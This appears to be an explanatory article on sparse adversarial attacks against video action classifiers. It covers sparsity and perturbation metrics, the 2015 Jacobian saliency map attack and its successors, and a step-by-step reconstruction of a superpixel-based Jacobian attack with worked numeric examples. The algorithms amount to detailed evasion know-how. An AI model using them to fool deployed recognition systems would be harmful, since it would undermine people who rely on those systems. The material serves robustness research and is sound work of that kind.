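# Sparse adversarial attacks on video recognition using superpixels and the Jacobian

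## Video classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the measures of sparsity

A video classifier, today almost always a neural network, gives a short clip one label from a fixed list, such as "archery" or "brushing teeth". An adversarial perturbation is a change to the clip, computed to make the network give a wrong label, though a person watching would usually still name the action correctly. Dense attacks may change every pixel of every frame, while sparse attacks leave most of the video unchanged. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a sparse attack as one that perturbs a small number of frames and a dense attack as one that perturbs all of them. Sparsity can also be measured by how many pixels change within a frame. The attack in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks via Superpixel-Based Jacobian Computation* (Du, Liu and Yan, 2022) groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour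 into superpixels, ranks these by how strongly the classifier's scores respond to them, and changes between a few hundred and a few thousand pixels in a whole clip.

### From a clip to class scores

Each pixel in a colour frame holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. Stacking the frames gives a tensor, an array with several axes, made up of T frames, H rows, W columns and C colour channels. A common input is 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, which has 16 × 112 × 112 = 200,704 pixel positions and, with three colours at each, 602,112 numbers. Some measures of an attack count positions and others count numbers, so their results for the same attack can differ by up to a factor of three.

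The classifier turns those 602,112 numbers into one raw score z per class. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The scores and probabilities are differentiable with respect to the input, so anyone with full access to the network can compute the forward derivative, which measures how much each class score would change if one input number changed slightly.

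Most early attacks target two networks, C3D and LRCN. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) introduced C3D. An ordinary image network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over the picture and takes a weighted sum at each position. C3D's kernels measure 3 × 3 × 3, so each sum also spans three successive frames. Of the kernel depths Tran and colleagues tested on one benchmark, three frames performed best and one frame performed worst. The full network has eight of these convolution layers, five pooling layers that keep only the largest value in each small block, two fully connected layers and a softmax. The first pooling layer keeps the number of frames unchanged and the other four halve it, so 16 frames shrink to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. By then, the network no longer represents each frame separately, and a perturbation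 in one frame has mixed with the content of the others.

LRCN, introduced in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues, 2014), runs the same image network on each frame separately and passes the results, in order, to an LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal memory carries information from one step to the next. The network outputs class probabilities at every frame, and the average over frames decides the label. Because of the memory, changing a frame can alter the predictions at that frame and every later one, so a change to the first frame can affect all sixteen predictions. On colour frames, however, LRCN reached 68.20% accuracy on the UCF101 benchmark, against 67.37% for a baseline that classified frames singly and averaged the results, so nearly all of its accuracy came from how individual frames look.

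Both designs date from 2014 and are now obsolete as classifiers. Newer papers attack other models. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) targets video foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain once and adapt to many tasks. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) targets networks that split the work among specialised sub-networks, and it still describes video recognition models as vulnerable.

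The test videos usually come from two collections, UCF101 and HMDB51. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) describes 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 human actions, at 320 by 240 pixels and 25 frames per second. The clips last 7.21 seconds on average, or about 180 frames. HMDB51 has clips of 51 actions, taken from films and web video. *HMDB* (Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues, 2011) reports 6,766 clips, with at least 101 per action; the current release on the Serre Lab's *HMDB51* page has 6,849.

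HMDB51 is harder than UCF101 because its scenery, such as the water in a swimming video, reveals much less about the action. This difference matters for attacks that change few frames. Kuehne and colleagues tried to recognise actions from crude colour statistics alone. On UCF50, the fifty-class predecessor that UCF101 absorbed, this gave 41.3% accuracy, not far below the 47.9% they got from features that include motion. On HMDB51, colour statistics gave 8.8% and the features that include motion gave 20.2%.

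Du and colleagues feed their classifiers 16 frames sampled evenly from each video, and build their LRCN from Inception V3, an image network, plus an LSTM. Before any attack, their C3D classified 85.88% of UCF101 test videos and 59.57% of HMDB51 test videos correctly, compared with 64.92% and 37.24% for their LRCN. They attack only videos that the model classifies correctly, so a 100% attack success rate against LRCN on HMDB51 applies only to the minority of videos it classified correctly.

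### What the attacker knows and wants

Let X be the clean clip and E the perturbation, a tensor of the same shape, so that the attacked clip is X + E. The classifier F returns a label, and y is the true label. An untargeted attack looks for an E such that F(X + E) ≠ y. A targeted attack picks a wrong label g in advance and needs F(X + E) = g. With 101 classes, any of 100 labels satisfies an untargeted attack, but only one satisfies a targeted attack.

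The attacker's access to the model matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. (NIST's broader definition also includes the training data.) Few outsiders have that much access to a deployed system, but NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits inputs and reads outputs. Those outputs may be scores for the classes or only the winning label, which gives the attacker much less information. Du and colleagues use scores in their black-box version, estimating the gradient from the model's outputs on randomly perturbed inputs with a method called natural evolution strategies. Haghjooei and Rezghi's *TenAd* (2025) uses only the top label.

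### Four ways to size a perturbation

Some rule has to keep E small, or the attacker could simply substitute a different video. The rules are mostly norms, functions that turn the whole tensor into one number:

- l0 counts the entries that are not zero. (Strictly it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)
- l2 is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- l-infinity is the largest absolute entry.
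- l2,1 takes the l2 norm of each frame separately and adds up the results: ‖E‖₂,₁ = Σₜ ‖Eₜ‖₂.

In a toy video of two frames with two greyscale pixels each, perturbation A changes both pixels in the first frame, and perturbation B changes one pixel in each frame.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | l0 | l2 | l-infinity | l2,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −4) | (0, 0) | 2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
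| B | (3, 0) | (0, −4) | 2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

The first three norms are the same for A and B. Only the l2,1 norm is larger when the perturbation is spread over two frames instead of one, so Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) chose it in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* for an attack meant to concentrate on few frames.

In colour video, the l0 norm can count either individual colour values or whole pixels, so recolouring one pixel can count as three changes or as one. Work on sparse image attacks often counts pixels. In the setting of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), for instance, the adversary may change at most k pixels, each to any value. This budget limits the number of changed pixels but not the size of each change. An l-infinity budget lets every pixel change, but only by a small amount.

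### The metrics in the attack papers

The fooling rate is the share of attacked videos that the model misclassifies:

FR = (misclassified attacked videos) / (all attacked videos).

Temporal sparsity is the share of frames left unchanged. With L perturbed frames out of T,

TS = 1 − L/T.

Wei and colleagues define the same quantity as the number of clean frames divided by the total number of frames. T is the length of the clip that enters the classifier, which need not be the length of the video. Perturbing one frame gives 93.75% in a 16-frame clip but 97.5% in the 40-frame videos that Wei and colleagues use.

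Spatial sparsity is the share of pixels left unchanged. With P perturbed pixel positions,

SS = 1 − P/(T × H × W).

Du and colleagues define sparsity in their text as the number of clean pixels divided by the total number of pixels in the video, but their formula divides by H alone, the letter they use elsewhere for frame height. Their results don't make clear which divisor they used. For LRCN, they report 187.4 changed pixels at 99.893% sparsity on one dataset and 170.8 at 99.880% on the other, which would imply clips of roughly 175,000 and 142,000 pixels for the same network. The counts of changed pixels are therefore safer to use than the percentages.

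If an attack changes 200 of the 200,704 pixel positions in the 16-frame clip, spatial sparsity is 1 − 200/200,704, or 99.90%, wherever the pixels lie. Temporal sparsity is 1 − 1/16 = 93.75% if all 200 are in one frame, but falls to 1 − 12/16 = 25% if they are spread over twelve. Concentrating the pixels changes 1.6% of a single frame, while spreading them changes about 17 pixels in each of twelve frames, and neither measure can be used to determine which a viewer would notice sooner. Temporal sparsity also ignores how much a frame is changed, so an attack that changes all 12,544 pixels of one frame still scores 93.75%. For attacks that perturb whole frames, temporal and spatial sparsity are equal.

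Mean absolute perturbation, or MAP, is the average size of the change, and papers use it as a stand-in for visibility:

MAP = (1/Z) × Σ |change|,

where Z is the size of the clip. Haghjooei and Rezghi set Z to all H × W × C × T numbers, and add a variant, MAP*, that averages only over the frames and regions an attack has perturbed. The choice matters enormously for sparse attacks. Suppose each of the 200 pixels moves by 30 levels in all three colours, and all of them lie in one frame. MAP over the clip is 18,000/602,112, about 0.03. Over the one perturbed frame it is 0.48, and over the changed numbers alone it is 30. A dense attack that shifted every number by 1 would score 1 on all three, far worse than the sparse one on the first count and far better on the last.

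Published MAP values also need checking against their own formulas. Du and colleagues report a MAP of 2.67 for an attack on C3D that changes an average of 211.5 pixels per clip. At the usual 112 by 112 input, changing that many pixels from black to white would give a MAP of about 0.27, or 0.81 if the colour channels are added instead of averaged, so the reported figure must use some other scaling. Haghjooei and Rezghi report a MAP of 59.59 and a MAP* of 3.72 for V-BAD, a dense attack, on HMDB51. The two values should agree for an attack that perturbs every frame, but they differ by a factor of 16, which is the number of frames, T. It looks as if the MAP column was never divided by T. MAP values are not comparable between papers, though comparisons within one table are probably fine.

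Haghjooei and Rezghi have a more basic complaint, that MAP is a poor measure of what people see. They add the same large constant to every pixel value in a clip, get a huge MAP, and show frames that look almost unchanged. Their example is strange, because the constant they mention, 256, exceeds the full range of an ordinary 8-bit pixel, and the resulting picture depends on how the software clips or rescales it. But their complaint seems right, since an average doesn't show where the changes are or whether they flicker.

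The last measure applies to black-box attacks. A query is one submission of a video to the model to read its output, and papers report the mean number per attacked video:

Q = (total queries) / (attacked videos).

A system's owners can limit or monitor queries, so an attack that needs 50,000 queries per video is a weaker threat than one that needs 50, even if both have the same fooling rate.

### Why researchers look for sparse attacks

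Sparse attacks are hoped to make the search easier, the changes less visible and the classifier better understood, but these claims are still to be tested. Du and colleagues argue that perturbing fewer pixels takes less computation and fewer queries. Perturbing two whole frames of the 16-frame clip does leave only 75,264 numbers to search instead of 602,112, but finding the right two frames also takes queries. A perturbation need not be sparse to shrink the search, since Haghjooei and Rezghi describe one that covers the entire clip with just 243 numbers, one for each row, column, colour and frame. Both Wei and colleagues and Du and colleagues expect people to notice a sparse change less, but Haghjooei and Rezghi object that an altered frame can stand out because its neighbours are clean. Du and colleagues also propose that the perturbed positions show which frames, and which parts of them,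 matter to the prediction. They may, although a small change could alter the prediction at a place the network doesn't normally rely on.

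## Selecting pixels with the Jacobian: the 2015 saliency map attack

Du and colleagues took their pixel ranking method from an attack on still images. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues developed that attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), against a network that classifies handwritten digits. It is a targeted white-box attack that changes a few pixels as much as possible until the network outputs the wrong label the attacker chose. Later papers call it the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA.

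### The forward derivative

Earlier attacks mostly used the gradient of a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from some desired output. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, finds which direction of change in each pixel helps the attacker, then shifts all the pixels at once by the same small amount, producing a dense perturbation.

Papernot and colleagues differentiate the class scores themselves. If xᵢ is one input value and zⱼ is the score of class j, the forward derivative is the table, or Jacobian matrix, with the entries

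J[i, j] = ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ.

For a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image of a digit, with ten possible labels, the matrix has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries. The word "forward" means that the computation applies the chain rule layer by layer from input to output, whereas training works backwards from the loss.

The loss gradient is one particular blend of the same entries. Let t be the target label, pₜ the probability that the network gives it, and −log pₜ the loss. Then

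∂loss/∂xᵢ = −(1 − pₜ) ∂zₜ/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ₜ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ.

An attacker can't tell from this total alone whether a pixel helps by raising the output for the target class or by lowering the outputs for other classes. The forward derivative gives a separate derivative for each class, so the attacker can combine them by a different rule.

Papernot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-input network that they trained to compute logical AND. The network outputs 0.11 at the inputs (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), so a change of 0.06 in one input flips the answer. The derivative is large between these points and small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change in input will greatly change the output.

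### The adversarial saliency map

For a given target t, the map uses two numbers per pixel:

- aᵢ = ∂zₜ/∂xᵢ, the effect on the target's score;
- bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ, the summed effect on all the other scores.

An attacker who brightens pixels wants a to be positive and b to be negative. The map for increasing pixels is therefore

S⁺ᵢ = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and aᵢ × |bᵢ| otherwise.

The map for decreasing pixels reverses both conditions:

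S⁻ᵢ = 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0, and |aᵢ| × bᵢ otherwise.

A pixel with a = 3 and b = −2 scores 6 on the first map and 0 on the second. The conditions are stricter than the attack needs, because a pixel with a = 3 and b = 2 scores 0 on both maps even though brightening it would raise the target digit's output by more than it would raise the other nine combined.

In their experiments, Papernot and colleagues use the scores from the last layer before the softmax, because the softmax makes the derivatives extreme. Using these raw scores also means the map can rank pixels differently from a loss gradient. Probabilities sum to 1, so any gain for the target is an equal loss for the other classes combined, and b always equals −a. Both sign conditions then reduce to a > 0, the pixel's score becomes a², and the map ranks pixels exactly as the gradient of −log pₜ does.

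### Why the attack picks pixels in pairs

Few single pixels meet both conditions on raw scores, so Papernot and colleagues evaluate pixels two at a time. They add the two a values, add the two b values, and apply the same test to the sums. Their example uses these derivatives:

| | a (target) | b (other classes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | fails, because b > 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | fails, because a < 0 |
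| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | passes, with a score of 26.55 |

Brightening the first pixel raises the other classes' scores slightly, and brightening the second lowers the target's score slightly. Each drawback is small compared with the other pixel's benefit, so the pair is a good choice.

Larger groups could work too, but Papernot and colleagues note that searching them would take more computation, since the number of combinations grows with the size of the group. The 784 pixels of a digit form 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples. Superpixels avoid that search because the segmentation fixes the groups in advance.

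### The greedy loop

The attack starts from the clean image, with every pixel available, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Among all available pairs with a > 0 and b < 0, find the one with the largest a × |b|.
3. Change both pixels by a fixed step θ.
4. Remove a chosen pixel from the search if it is now fully black or fully white.
5. Stop if the network gives the target label, the number of rounds reaches its limit, or no pixels remain.

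Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the main experiments use θ = +1, so each chosen pixel turns fully white in one step and can't be chosen again. The attack recomputes the derivatives each round to reflect the changes so far, but it never reverses a change.

The attack also never checks whether a change helped. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but this attack makes the largest change it can. Measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* suggest that this is a serious weakness. The paper compares the predicted effect of a full pixel change with its true effect on the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. On nine networks for small colour photographs, all trained to resist attacks, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five networks for larger photographs, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. When the paper's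 newer attack accepted every proposed change, instead of only those that reduced the margin, it left 9 to 29 percentage points more images correctly classified. The 2015 attack chooses its pixels differently, but it relies on the same kind of prediction.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.41% of test digits correctly. They took 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network misclassify every image as each of the nine other digits, a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could change at most 14.5% of an image's pixels, a limit they chose after finding that a higher one barely raised the success rate.

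The attack reached the target label in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784, setting each to full intensity. Every sample took less than a second to make.

The hardest digits to produce were 1 and 7, which were much harder than the easiest, 0, 8 and 9. For difficult pairs of original and target digits, the extra pixels went into changing the network's original label. After that, reaching the target took about as many pixels as usual. Papernot and colleagues also retrained the network with 18,000 attacked digits added to its training set. This made the attack harder but did not stop it. Its success rate fell by 7.2%, and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%.

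Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, with 3.62% of pixels changed on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit. Digits are also bright strokes on a black background, which leaves few pixels to darken. The success rate also depends on the test conditions. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, removed the limit on changed pixels and counted only the easiest wrong label for each image. Darkening, again on raw scores, then fooled one digit network on 99.1% of images, changing an average of 44.5 pixels.

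In another experiment, the attack started from a completely black image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels it switched on formed a recognisable digit, which Papernot and colleagues take as evidence that the map identifies features relevant to each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with their own stronger attack, and none of the resulting digits were recognisable. Du and colleagues hope that the positions their attack perturbs show what matters to a video classifier. The digit experiments give reason to be cautious about that interpretation, because the attack that needed fewer pixels produced the less meaningful pictures.

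### What the human study tested

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They showed each person images and asked whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images shown | Judged to be a digit | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Below 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| Above 14.29% of pixels changed | not stated | 71% |

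A further experiment varied how strongly each pixel changed. People read the digits about as well as unaltered ones when the step θ was at most 0.7 in either direction, and slightly worse at full strength. (The experiments list 461 participants between them, so some people presumably took part in more than one.)

The 14.29% threshold probably reflects the attack's pixel limit more than human vision. It equals 112 of 784 pixels, the most the attack can change under its 14.5% limit, at two pixels per round for 56 rounds. People's accuracy may have started falling with far fewer pixels changed. The typical attack changes far fewer than 112 pixels, though, so the threshold's exact position matters little for the main result.

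Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read the digit, not whether they noticed that it had changed. Their questions therefore can't establish their claim that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation". White specks on a black background are easy to see. Carlini and Wagner describe their own sparse changes to digits as visually noticeable, even though they alter only 16 pixels on average. *SparseFool* (2018), which introduces another sparse attack, notes that the noise can become quite perceptible as more pixels change. Papernot and colleagues also found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in attacked digits than in clean ones. A viewer of an attacked video could likewise name the action correctly and still notice the changed pixels.

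### The cost on large images

Carlini and Wagner tried the attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Their network receives each photograph as 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 colour values, and the attack treats each value as a separate pixel. Searching all pairs takes about 2³⁶, or 69 billion, operations per round. When Carlini and Wagner stopped searching over pairs, success fell sharply, so they report the attack as failing on every image. The 16-frame video clip, with 602,112 values, has about five times as many pairs as each photograph.

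The pair search may be unnecessary in some versions. If the attack uses probabilities instead of raw scores, b equals −a, so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest a. Carlini and Wagner report that this version also fails on ImageNet, but they attribute the failure to the pair search, so their result may reflect the implementation more than the method.

### Extending the attack to recurrent networks

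The 2015 attack assumes a feedforward network, in which information flows from input to output without loops. C3D is feedforward, but LRCN is not because its LSTM contains a loop, and the 2015 derivation gives no method for differentiating through it.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved this by unfolding the network. A recurrent network computes its state at step t from its previous state and the current input:

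h(t) = φ(h(t − 1), x(t)).

The same formula gives h(t − 1) in terms of h(t − 2), and so on back to the start. Substituting each expression into the next replaces the loop with a chain of identical layers, one per time step. The chain rule then gives ∂y(j)/∂x(i), the effect of input step i on output step j through every path between them.

They tested this on an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It averages its internal results over all the words before producing a label, much as LRCN averages its predictions over frames. The network represents each word as 128 numbers, but an attacker can't choose those numbers freely, because most combinations don't correspond to any word. The attack therefore picks a word in the review and searches a 10,000-word dictionary for the replacement that changes those numbers in the directions closest to those the Jacobian indicates. It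 repeats this until the label changes. In one case it replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent".

The attack made the network misclassify all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. Before the attack, the network's accuracy was 100% on these reviews and 78.21% on unseen ones. Papernot and colleagues leave the grammar and meaning of the altered reviews to future work.

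The experiment shows that the Jacobian is useful against a recurrent network, but it doesn't test the saliency map, which was left out because with only two labels, lowering one probability automatically raises the other. A second experiment, on artificial sequences of ten steps, comes closer to testing it. To alter one output step, the attack changes the input steps that affect it strongly and affect the other outputs weakly. The paper gives an example but no success rate. Video frames should be easier to attack than text in one respect, since a pixel can take any brightness and the attack doesn't have to pick replacements from a dictionary.

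### Later variants

Carlini and Wagner criticized the use of raw scores because the map then treats all the other classes as equally important. Suppose brightening a pixel would raise the target's score by 10 and the least likely class's score by 15. The map rejects the pixel, even though the least likely class would still have almost no chance of being predicted.

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, address this by weighting each rival class by its current probability, so that

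bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ.

This is the second term of the loss gradient given earlier, so the correction moves the saliency map back towards the quantity it was meant to improve on. Their "Taylor" variant also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by the distance between its current value and full brightness, because a pixel that is nearly white has little room to change. They compared the variants on test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, allowing 56 rounds in each case:

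| Variant | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

Combey and colleagues measured a success rate of 87% for the original attack, compared with 97% in 2015 under the same limit. They attribute the difference to their more accurate network, and they measured 96.7% on a second, less accurate one. But their main network's accuracy on test digits was 99.49%, only slightly above the 2015 network's 99.41%. The attack's success rate can evidently differ by ten points between networks with nearly the same accuracy, so a result from a single network is at best a rough guide.

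It is unclear whether raw scores are the right choice. Wiyatno and Xu, counting the easiest target for each image, found that the brightening attack changed fewer values with probabilities than with raw scores (17.9 against 52.0 on MNIST and 15.5 against 42.2 on CIFAR-10). Carlini and Wagner, who picked targets at random, also found probabilities better on MNIST (45 against 56) but much worse on CIFAR-10 (110 against 58). If probabilities work as well as raw scores, the separate class derivatives add little, because with probabilities the map only reproduces the ranking from a loss gradient.

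Wiyatno and Xu also made two more flexible versions of the attack. The non-targeted version lowers the score of the true label and accepts any wrong one. In each round, the maximal version considers every label, and both brightening and darkening, and picks the best pair. Using probabilities, the maximal version changed 14.1 values on MNIST, compared with 17.9 for the brightening attack, but 19.1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.5. The comparison favours the older attack because its figures count only the easiest target, found by trying all nine.

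### The attacks that overtook it

Carlini and Wagner's own sparse attack starts with every pixel open to change and removes pixels from that set, whereas the 2015 attack starts with no changed pixels and adds them. In each round, it finds a small perturbation that produces the target label, then bars the pixel that contributes least from changing again. It stops when it can no longer reach the target. On MNIST, with random targets, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 to 56 for the two versions of the 2015 attack. It also succeeded on every ImageNet photograph they tried, changing an average of 410 pixels for a random target. But it is slow. Combey and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to make nine attacked versions of one CIFAR-10 image with it, compared with 100 seconds with their own variants.

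SparseFool, an untargeted attack, avoids much of that computation. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), its perturbations on MNIST were 2.9 times sparser than those of the 2015 attack, and it ran 4.7 times faster. The 2015 attack also slowed down much more than SparseFool as image size increased.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, compare their method with eleven other sparse attacks, but the 2015 attack isn't among them. The l0 norm counts changed values, so it has no useful gradient. σ-zero replaces it with the smooth sum Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), where δᵢ is the change to one input value and σ is a small constant. Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. Gradient descent can minimise this sum, and the attack resets the smallest changes to exactly zero as it runs. On four ImageNet networks, the median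 number of changed values ranged from 3 to 23. These attacks were untargeted, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the 410 pixels above.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes the newest attack covered here, a gradient-guided random search that, like the 2015 attack, uses derivatives to suggest pixels. Unlike the 2015 loop, it keeps a change only if it reduces the margin, and it can swap out pixels it chose earlier. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, it left 3% to 12% of images correctly classified when allowed to change 20 pixels, while σ-zero left 19% to 37%.

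## The superpixel Jacobian attack on video, step by step

Du and colleagues reuse the saliency map of the 2015 attack, which favours inputs that raise the target class's score and lower the others. They adapt it to video by grouping pixels into superpixels before scoring them, and by choosing a frame before choosing anything inside it. In the white-box version, the attacker computes the derivatives directly from the network. The published description has gaps, and one formula contradicts the text around it, so anyone reimplementing the attack has to guess several details.

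### How SLIC divides a frame

The superpixels come from SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) introduced in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. SLIC adapts k-means, a standard method that sorts points into k groups, each around a centre that moves as the group changes. It describes each pixel with five numbers, three for colour and two for position, so the pixels in a group have similar colours and lie close together.

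For a frame of N pixels, the user picks k, the approximate number of superpixels. The algorithm then does the following:

1. Place k centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k). Move each one to the flattest spot in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, so that it doesn't start on an edge or a noisy pixel.
2. Compare each centre with the pixels in the 2S by 2S square around it, and assign every pixel to the nearest centre.
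3. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Ten rounds are enough for most images.
5. Reassign stray pixels that have no connection to the rest of their group.

"Nearest" in step 2 combines colour and position:

D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² × m²),

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in the frame, and m sets how much position counts. Suppose S = 5 and m = 10. A centre that differs from a pixel by 6 in colour and lies 5 pixels away is at a distance of √(36 + 100) = 11.7. Another centre differs by 12 in colour but lies only 2 pixels away, at a distance of √(144 + 16) = 12.6, so the pixel joins the centre with the closer colour. With m = 20, the distances become 20.9 and 14.4, and the pixel joins the closer neighbour instead. A large m therefore gives compact, regular superpixels, while a small m gives irregular ones that follow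 the edges of objects more tightly.

SLIC compares each centre only with nearby pixels, so its running time grows with the number of pixels and hardly depends on k. Achanta and colleagues timed it at 0.36 seconds on a 320 by 240 image and 14.94 seconds on a 2048 by 1536 image, which is about 41 times as long for about 41 times as many pixels.

Du and colleagues set k to 500 for UCF101 and 1,000 for HMDB51. If k counts the superpixels in one frame, and frames measure 112 by 112 pixels, an average superpixel has about 25 pixels on UCF101 and 12 or 13 on HMDB51. (They also use the letter K for the number of pixels inside a superpixel. On that reading, 500 would leave a frame with only 25 superpixels, but they tune the value as a parameter of the superpixel step, so a count of superpixels seems more likely.)

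SLIC can also group pixels across successive frames into "supervoxels" by adding a third dimension to its distance measure. In the video attack's notation, however, each superpixel belongs to a single frame. This suits an attack designed to leave some frames untouched, since changing a supervoxel could alter several frames at once.

### The steps of the attack

Let ψᵢⱼ be superpixel j in frame i, F_c the classifier's score for class c, and g the target label. The attack works as follows:

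1. Choose g.
2. Run SLIC on every frame, once.
3. Compute the derivative of every class score with respect to every superpixel, λ_cij = ∂F_c/∂ψᵢⱼ.
4. Give each superpixel a saliency score, Sᵢⱼ = λ_gij × Σ_c≠g |λ_cij|, if its derivatives have the right signs, and 0 otherwise.
5. Add up the scores in each frame, Sᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ. The frame with the largest total is the key frame.
6. Take the n superpixels with the highest scores in that frame.
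7. Choose n pixels inside them and change each by a fixed step η.
8. If all the chosen pixels have reached their brightness limit, double n.
9. Go back to step 3, and stop when the network outputs g or the number of rounds runs out.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses g freely. In an untargeted attack, the algorithm sets g to the wrong class "closest to the original sample", defined as the label i, other than the true label y, that minimises loss(i, y). Taken literally, this formula compares two labels and doesn't include the video. The intended loss is probably that of the network's output on the video with respect to label i, which would make g the class with the second-highest score.

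Step 3 also needs some interpretation, because a superpixel is not an input to the network. The natural way to define its derivative is to suppose that all its pixels brighten by the same tiny amount. By the chain rule, the superpixel's derivative is then the sum of its pixels' derivatives. An average would equally fit the remark by Du and colleagues that pixels in a superpixel share the same gradient. Summing favors large superpixels, since doubling a superpixel's size with the same derivative at every pixel quadruples its score. Under either definition, opposite effects cancel. For example, if four pixels have target derivatives of 4, 3, −5 and −1, the sum is only 1, although the first two pixels would be good choices on their own.

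The step η is 3% of the difference between the brightest and darkest pixel values in the frame, and the attack keeps every pixel between those two values. In a frame that uses the full range from 0 to 255, a pixel moves 7.65 levels per round and needs 34 rounds to go from black to white. The main 2015 experiments made that change in a single step. Smaller steps should make each change less visible, but the attack may need to change more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu measured this trade-off on handwritten digits with their maximal version of the 2015 attack. They cut the step from the full range to a tenth of it and capped the total change per pixel at half the range. The average number of changed values rose from 14.9 to 31.5, but the l2 norm of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

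The 2015 attack drops saturated pixels from its search, but the video attack keeps them. Once all the chosen pixels are at their limit, the next round computes the same derivatives, selects the same pixels and changes nothing, which Du and colleagues call an "endless loop". Doubling n avoids this by adding new superpixels and pixels to the selection, though the saturated ones stay in it. Removing the saturated pixels would probably have worked too, without changing n.

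The text has n start at 1, but the experiments use n = 3 and allow up to 800 rounds.

### A toy example

This example uses a clip with two frames, each divided into three superpixels, and a network with three classes. The true class is A, the target is B, and C is another wrong class. The table gives invented derivatives of the raw scores. The saliency column follows the rule in the text by Du and colleagues, which requires the target's derivative to be positive and those of the other classes to be negative.

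| Superpixel | A (true) | B (target) | C | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −2 | 3 | −1 | 3 × (2 + 1) = 9 |
| 1b | −1 | 2 | −3 | 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 |
| 1c | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Frame 1** | | | | **17** |
| 2a | −2 | 4 | −1 | 4 × (2 + 1) = 12 |
| 2b | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2c | −5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Frame 2** | | | | **12** |

Frame 1 has the larger total, so it becomes the key frame. With n = 1, the attack selects superpixel 1a and brightens one pixel in it by η.

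Suppose that pixel starts at 230, the limits are 0 and 255, and the derivatives barely change between rounds. The pixel goes to 237.65, then 245.3, then 252.95, and reaches 255 in the fourth round. If the network still doesn't output B, n doubles to 2 and the attack adds superpixel 1b. In a real network, the derivatives shift as pixels change, so the attack may move to frame 2 before that happens.

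The attack doesn't choose the frame that contains the best superpixel, 2a. Adding up all the scores in a frame favors frames with many moderately useful superpixels, even though the attack will change only n of them. When n is small, it would make more sense to compare frames by the sum of their n highest scores. In the example, this would select frame 2 and superpixel 2a when n = 1.

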